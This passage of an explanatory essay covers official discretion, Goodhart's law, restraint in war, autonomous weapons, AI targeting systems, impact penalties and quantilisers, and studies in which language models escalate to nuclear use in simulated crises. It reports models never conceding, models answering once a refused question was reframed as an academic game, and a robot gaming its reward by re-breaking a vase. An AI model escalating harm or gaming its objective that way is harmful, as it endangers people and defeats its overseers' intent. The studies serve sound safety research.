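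The doctrine has had more effect on punishment. In *Venables*, the Home Secretary had set the minimum time in custody for two boys who had committed murder at the age of ten. Oswald (2018) explains in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* that the Lords found he had wrongly taken account of public demands and newspaper campaigns. They also objected to his policy of ignoring how the boys developed in custody, which left him unable to respond to any progress they made.

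Oswald argues that these old rules can govern decisions made with the help of algorithms. An official could then treat a program's recommendation as a normal starting point, much as the ministry treated its £25 limit. But the official would act unlawfully by treating the recommendation as final or refusing to hear why a case is different. If Judge Joe worked in an English welfare office, he could lawfully agree with his program only if he had really listened to such arguments first.

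The test is harder to apply to a learned system, because an applicant needs to know what the policy already covers before offering something new. British Oxygen could see that the ministry had looked only at the price of each item. Durham's police force has used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to help custody officers decide who might join a rehabilitation programme. That model has more than 4.2 million decision points, so it is harder for a suspect to see what it already takes into account. Oswald suggests giving people the gist of the factors that weigh against them in time for them to respond.

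A public body could also publish a list of the algorithm's inputs and treat any information outside it as new. If health is not an input, an official would have to hear about an applicant's illness before adopting the recommendation. This would work less well for a language model that is given the whole file, since nearly everything in the file is then an input, whether or not it affected the recommendation.

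The doctrine guarantees a hearing but not a lenient result. It also protects only the discretion that the law grants, so if Parliament itself makes a rule with no exceptions, officials have no discretion to fetter. And a clerk with 90 seconds per case may not have time to depart from a recommendation, even when the law allows it.

### A parole board with a perfect score

Even officials who have discretion may stop using it if their employer judges them by a number. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. A number usually tracks a goal only under certain conditions. When officials gain by improving the number, they look for the easiest way to do so, which may have nothing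 to do with the goal.

Imagine a parole board considering 100 prisoners, 10 of whom would reoffend if released. The government judges the board only by how many people reoffend after release. The board would record 10 failures if it freed everyone and none if it freed nobody, even though freeing nobody would mean holding 90 people needlessly.

Suppose the board could also use a risk score to free the safer half, of whom 2 would reoffend. It would then prevent 8 offences and hold 42 people needlessly. To compare the three policies, let *k* again be the number of needless detentions worth accepting to prevent one offence. The total harm is *k* times the number of offences committed, plus the number of needless detentions.

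| Policy | Offences | Needless detentions | Harm if *k* = 3 | Harm if *k* = 10 | Harm if *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free all 100 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Free the safer 50 | 2 | 42 | 48 | 62 | 102 |
| Free nobody | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Each policy is best for some value of *k*, and freeing nobody is best only when *k* is above 24. But the government's target makes freeing nobody look best at any value of *k*, because it doesn't count needless detentions. If the board followed the target, it would be acting as if no number of needless detentions could outweigh one offence, a view hardly anyone would defend openly.

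Switching to the reoffending rate among those released wouldn't solve the problem, since the board could free only the safest prisoner and very probably have a rate of zero. A better risk score wouldn't solve it either, because a board that wants no failures would use the score to find more people to keep in prison.

Needless detentions are neglected, and they are also difficult to identify. When a released prisoner commits a robbery, there is a victim and perhaps a headline. Nobody, including the prisoners themselves, can tell which 90 would have gone home and committed no crime.

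### Why officials want numbers, and what numbers do to them

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials tend to adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. Secure professionals can ask people to rely on their judgement. In the nineteenth century, for example, leading British actuaries told Parliament that no fixed formula could replace their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, had powerful opponents who challenged its choice of dams and harbours, and it developed increasingly formal calculations of costs and benefits to defend its choices.

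On this account, numbers inform the decision and also protect the official who makes it. The Virginia judges who found it safer to release someone with a low risk score were in the position Porter describes, as is a parole board after a released prisoner has killed someone. The need for this protection discourages mercy in particular, because a merciful official could have followed the usual rule and chose not to. If the decision goes wrong, "I felt that this person deserved a chance" is a poor defence before a hostile committee.

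Porter's argument also implies that abolishing the numbers would not restore good judgement. Officials would still face distrust, and might protect themselves by refusing everyone. The Bureau of Prisons, for example, released very few people even though it had no reoffending target.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper effect, which he calls value capture. A person or group with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to act on that version instead. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to improve their health and ends up caring about the step count, even on days when rest would be healthier.

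Goodhart's law requires only that officials respond to incentives, while value capture means that the score changes what they care about. A parole board member who keeps a prisoner inside to protect the board's score, and feels bad about it, is only responding to an incentive. A member who comes to see a reoffence as the only thing that can go wrong has undergone value capture. The first member would become more lenient as soon as the government dropped the target, but the second might not see a reason to change.

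Value capture resembles what Howell calls foundational deference, in which a person adopts a value from outside, but the board member never asked anyone what to value. A ministry chose a measure because it was easy to collect, and after some years that measure had become the member's idea of good work.

### What counting can reveal

Unmeasured discretion is still unattractive because it can hide favouritism. An official can favour people who went to a prestigious school, and each decision will look reasonable by itself. The bias usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions.

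The compassionate release figures show how useful this can be. Without them, a prisoner refused in Southern Iowa might blame a weak application, when the district had refused all 81 applications. The figures can also weaken a suspicion of racial discrimination. In the 2025 fiscal year, judges granted 13.9 per cent of motions from white prisoners, 13.1 per cent from Black prisoners and 15.2 per cent from Hispanic prisoners. These raw rates don't account for the strength of each case, so they can't rule out discrimination, but they suggest that a prisoner's district matters far more than race. Judges granted 19.4 per cent of motions from women and 13.6 per cent from men.

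Measurement can even help estimate the neglected column in the parole table. Suppose a board assigns cases to its members at random, 100 to each. A strict member frees 40 people, of whom 3 reoffend, and a lenient member frees 60, of whom 5 reoffend. Because random assignment makes the two groups of prisoners similar, the lenient member's 20 extra releases led to about 2 extra reoffences. The strict member is therefore probably holding about 18 people who would not have reoffended. Nobody can tell which 18, and real comparisons would need many more cases, but a government could publish that estimate beside the number of reoffences.

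The effect of publishing the new estimate depends largely on how the government uses it. If the government ranks and pays members by the estimate, they will start to manage that number too. If it asks the strict member to explain some refusals, the member can answer that the cases were unusual, and may be right.

Congress tried something similar in 2018. It let prisoners apply to the courts for compassionate release, and it also ordered the Bureau of Prisons to report how many people had died while their requests were pending. Previously, a bureau that worried only about releasing the wrong person could ignore those deaths.

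## Restraint in the use of power

Restraint is choosing not to use a power one has, and people usually reserve the word for powers that hurt or coerce someone. A police officer who could lawfully draw a gun on a shouting man but talks to him instead is showing restraint. For decades the Bureau of Prisons had the power to ask courts to release dying prisoners and rarely used it, but few people would praise the Bureau for restraint.

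### Other reasons for holding back

A soldier who doesn't fire at someone in his sights is showing restraint if he would still hold fire with a working rifle, no law against shooting and no doubt that the target is an enemy. If he holds fire only because the rifle has jammed, he is unable to shoot. If he spares an enemy who has surrendered only because killing prisoners is a crime, he is obeying a prohibition. If he holds fire only because he can't tell whether the target is an enemy, he is being cautious about the facts.

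Mercy is harder to separate from restraint, because a soldier who spares an enemy out of concern for him shows both. But restraint can have other motives, as when a general decides against shelling a town because the army will need its people's cooperation after the war. Restraint also needs no particular beneficiary. A government that could lawfully read everyone's letters but leaves them sealed shows restraint without showing mercy to anyone.

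### Soldiers who did not shoot

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer collected five accounts of soldiers who had an easy chance to kill an enemy and hesitated. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German bathing about 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along a trench holding up his trousers. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu was aiming at an Austrian officer when the Austrian lit a cigarette, which made Lussu want one too. Lussu asked whether his corporal would shoot instead, and the corporal also refused.

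The laws of war allowed all of these soldiers to fire, since enemy soldiers are legitimate targets at any time unless they are wounded or captured. They did not doubt that the men they refused to shoot were enemies. Walzer compares their refusals to acts beyond the call of duty, except that the soldiers did less than was permitted rather than more than was required.

Some cases fit the definition better than others. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, so he held back partly because he lacked the ability. Graves avoided killing the bather himself but made sure that somebody else could. Lussu is the clearest example, although he believed it was his duty to fire. Restraint may also put other people at risk. At Anzio in the Second World War, the British soldier Raleigh Trevelyan had his men scare off, rather than shoot, a German who had wandered into their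 line of fire. A sergeant objected that the German's friends would now learn where the trenches were.

Some philosophers doubt that soldiers should be free to shoot in such cases. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *War Crimes and Just War*, Larry May would decide who is a legitimate target by how well they can defend themselves. A man in a bath can hardly defend himself, so sparing him might be a duty. During the American Civil War, the Union Army's code said that soldiers should not fire on sentries except to drive them in. A sniper who spared a sentry in 1917 was showing restraint, but under that code he would have been obeying a rule.

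### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and waited for confirmation instead of reporting an attack to his superiors. No confirmation came, because sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and he held back because he doubted the alarm, although people often credit him with restraint. He later explained that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. Some invented numbers illustrate his reasoning. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real attack, so an alarm would mean roughly a 1 per cent chance of attack. If only 1 in 20 real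 attacks would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

A program with those numbers would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. His decision is no less admirable for that, since he had only minutes to make it and his instructions were to pass the warning on. But it was a judgement about evidence rather than an act of restraint. It would have been restraint if a leader had known that the missiles were real and still declined to retaliate, because killing millions of people in return would save nobody. More accurate sensors would not make a leader or a machine make that choice.

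### Machines without fear or anger

In *Ethical robots in warfare*, Arkin (2009) argues that robots could eventually behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. Arkin, an American roboticist whose research the US Army supported, points out that engineers can build robots without fear, anger, frustration or a desire for revenge, all of which can lead soldiers to commit crimes. A robot also does not have to protect itself, because a commander can accept its loss. It can therefore wait to see whether a figure in a doorway is armed, when a frightened soldier might shoot. Arkin adds that robots could watch the soldiers beside them and report abuses.

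These are serious advantages, but they mostly concern caution and obedience to the law. A robot that followed the laws of war perfectly would shoot Graves's bather, because the law permits it. Its designers could add a rule against shooting naked men, but that rule would not cover Lussu's Austrian, who was fully dressed, or Trevelyan's German, who was enjoying the sunrise.

Critics reply that a robot without anger would also lack the reluctance to kill. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that most front-line soldiers he studied in the Second World War never fired their weapons. Later historians have questioned his evidence, but if he was even partly right, this reluctance has saved many lives. MacCleery (2026), in *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*, appeals to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to a part of the brain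 that handles emotion. These patients could still analyse a problem and describe the trade-offs, but they decided badly or could not decide at all. This is good evidence that people need emotion to make decisions, but weaker evidence about machines, which may not depend on emotion.

Arkin could accept that robots would lack this reluctance and still argue that they would save lives. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, soldiers unlawfully kill 20 people out of fear or anger and spare 5 people they could lawfully have killed. Robots that always followed the law would spare the 20 and kill the 5, so 15 fewer people would die. Nobody has reliable figures, and different figures could reverse the result.

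*Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility* also suggests that robots might follow the laws of war better than soldiers, but it lists several counterarguments. One is that armies may not want robots to have the right to refuse an order. Lussu could refuse to shoot, but a robot that cannot refuse will be only as restrained as its commander wants. Another is that robots may make governments more willing to go to war. If robots cut the deaths in each war by 10 per cent but made wars 20 per cent more common, total deaths would rise by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

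Neither counterargument implies that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. *Robots and Respect* finds the theoretical case for that stronger claim weaker than critics have sometimes said, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

### The encyclical on lethal decisions

In paragraph 197 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV also argues that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, and that this violates the principle that armed force should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence.

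*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the US Catholic bishops (USCCB), quotes paragraph 198, which rules out giving artificial systems "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions". The reason given in the paragraph is that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. Lussu's account shows the effect of such recognition, which came when a cigarette made him see his target as a man.

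According to the same paragraph, any technology that lets people attack without seeing human faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. This seems plausible, but it applies equally to artillery, whose crews have rarely seen the people they kill. An autonomous weapon with a good camera might even capture more faces than a gunner sees. The argument from distance therefore counts against much of modern warfare, so the case against autonomous weapons in particular has to rest on conscience and responsibility.

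Another dispute concerns paragraph 192, which describes just war theory as outdated. That theory sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) objects that the encyclical still relies on the theory's principles, including last resort and the protection of civilians, and offers no replacement. If the theory is outdated, the source of the "rigorous ethical constraints" required in paragraph 197 is unclear.

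In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Love (2026) replies that Leo has not overturned the tradition. On this reading, Leo objects to people using it to justify almost any war, but keeps a narrow exception for self-defence and the protections for civilians. Love, who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, also points to three requirements in the encyclical: people must be able to trace each decision to a human being, force must stay under effective human control, and countries must agree on a shared framework to curb the arms race.

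This answers much of the charge of inconsistency, because someone can reject a theory as a licence for war and still accept the limits it places on fighting. It doesn't fully answer the critic's question, since a country defending itself still needs to know how much force is too much. The ban in paragraph 198 is less open to this criticism, because the argument for it doesn't depend on any theory of when war is just.

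### Targets in Gaza and Iran

Requiring human control means little if the person in control has no time to think. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

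The officers spoke anonymously. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, described its databases as tools for analysts, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, one reviewer could approve 180 people an hour, and the system would have marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 by mistake. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice that a target is a woman, but it leaves little time for the sort of hesitation Lussu describes. Participants in the experiments on moral advice also seemed to check only for obvious faults.

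On 28 February 2026 an American missile strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. MacCleery reports at least 168 dead, most of them children. The school had once been part of a naval base, and US military intelligence still classified it as a military target, although a wall had separated it from the base since 2016. MacCleery also blames 90 per cent cuts to the Pentagon programme that maintained no-strike lists and verified targets.

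AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system that US forces used in Iran, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

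Whatever part AI played, the known error was factual. Even a restrained officer would have had no special reason to spare the building if they believed it belonged to a naval base. More time might still have helped, because someone had to compare an old database entry with recent satellite pictures, and apparently nobody did so in time. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though each target may have had a longer review because many teams can work at once.

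### Writing a limit into the objective

If people can't be relied on to hold back at that speed, designers might try to make the system do it. One method is an impact penalty, which lowers an action's score according to how much the action changes the world:

score = benefit − *λ* × change

Here *λ* (lambda) is a weight the designer chooses. Suppose a security system finds an intruder in a hospital's computers. It can do nothing, disconnect the one infected computer, or shut down the whole 200-computer network. The designer measures change by the number of computers that lose their connection.

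| Action | Benefit | Change | Score if *λ* = 0.01 | Score if *λ* = 0.1 | Score if *λ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnect one computer | 6 | 1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | −4 |
| Shut down the network | 10 | 200 | 8 | −10 | −1,990 |

With a small weight, the system shuts down the hospital's network, and with a very large one it ignores the intruder. Any weight between about 0.02 and 6 makes it disconnect only the infected computer, so the designer doesn't need to choose it precisely. The bigger problem is that disconnecting the infected computer counts as a change of 1 even if that computer controls a ventilator.

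The designer also has to decide what to compare the result with. If the system compares it with the world as it was before, it may try to stop people from changing anything. If it compares it with what would have happened without the system, it may undo its good work. A robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

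The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different method, the quantiliser, in 2016. Instead of choosing the action with the highest score, a quantiliser starts with the actions that people ordinarily take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. Let *p*(*a*) be the ordinary probability of an action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its cost, which is never negative. Each action in the best fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. The expected cost is therefore

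Σ (over the best fraction) [*p*(*a*) ÷ *q*] × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × Σ (over all actions) *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The last sum is the ordinary expected cost, so when *q* is 0.1, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most ten times the ordinary one. The bound holds even if nobody has measured the cost. Suppose officers' responses to border incidents start a war once in 1,000 times, and a faulty score ranks the disastrous response highest. A system that always picks the top-scoring response will start a war at the first incident. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has at most a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

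That is a great improvement, but a 1 per cent risk of war is still high, and it accumulates. Over 100 independent incidents, the chance of at least one war would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with about 10 per cent for ordinary officers. A quantiliser also works well only if ordinary behaviour is tolerable. If guards at a prison routinely beat the inmates, the ordinary actions a quantiliser chooses from there include beatings. It will not choose an unusual act of kindness unless the score favours it. If one soldier in 1,000 would spare the man with the cigarette, and the score counts enemies killed, that choice will not be in the best tenth.

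### Is a built-in limit restraint?

A lorry whose speed limiter holds it to 90 kilometres an hour isn't showing restraint. The hospital system doesn't seem to be showing restraint either when it leaves the network running. It picks the option with the highest score, as it always does, and with *λ* at 0.1 a shutdown scores −10. The people who installed the penalty may be showing restraint, if they could have had a more powerful system and keep the penalty when it becomes inconvenient.

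But a built-in limit doesn't rule out restraint, because people also get much of theirs from parents and teachers. A more useful test is how a system acts in cases the limit doesn't cover. A technician who cares about the patients will stop before disconnecting a ventilator, whatever the formula measures. A system that reliably did the same in unforeseen cases would be much harder to dismiss as merely limited. Some people would still say that restraint requires feeling tempted to use a power and resisting, though for the patient it matters more that the system stops.

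### Simulated nuclear crises

Developers also train language models to avoid harm, and researchers have tested how well that training holds in simulated wars. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

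At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

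GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model when a game had no deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those games and lost every one it played against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave it a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute limit. Even under a deadline, it tried to confine its strikes to military targets.

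The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins. Conceding therefore tends to lose territory, and civilian deaths don't affect who wins, so a person trying to win would also have reason to escalate. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction, with no real people to spare.

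Another explanation Payne offers is that models lack fear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, fear of nuclear war helped to restrain both Kennedy and Khrushchev. This complicates Arkin's argument, because fear can make a president hold back even though it makes a soldier shoot too soon. The argument may therefore be stronger for a robot at a checkpoint than for an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis.

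In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with five possible responses, from no escalation to a nuclear strike, and asked each question five times. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers but threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap.

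Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include one. That is still well below 95 per cent, and the rest of the gap may come from the rules, the deadlines or the way each side provokes the other.

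The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

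The nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) faced a simpler choice. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game without risk of retaliation, so prudence gave them no reason to hold back. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt was in Japanese than when it was in English, though nothing else in it changed. Whatever made those models hold back depended on the prompt's language, which has no bearing on whether a strike is justified. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but took part once the researchers presented it as an academic game.

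In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) warn against treating such simulations as evidence about human leaders. They suggest that models escalate partly because of the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie would like strategists to write more about how to end a war or live with losing one.

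Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that models already advise human strategists. A model that only advises can still affect how much restraint a leader shows. If it never proposes a concession, and none of the models in Payne's games did, a leader with 20 minutes to choose may not think of one.
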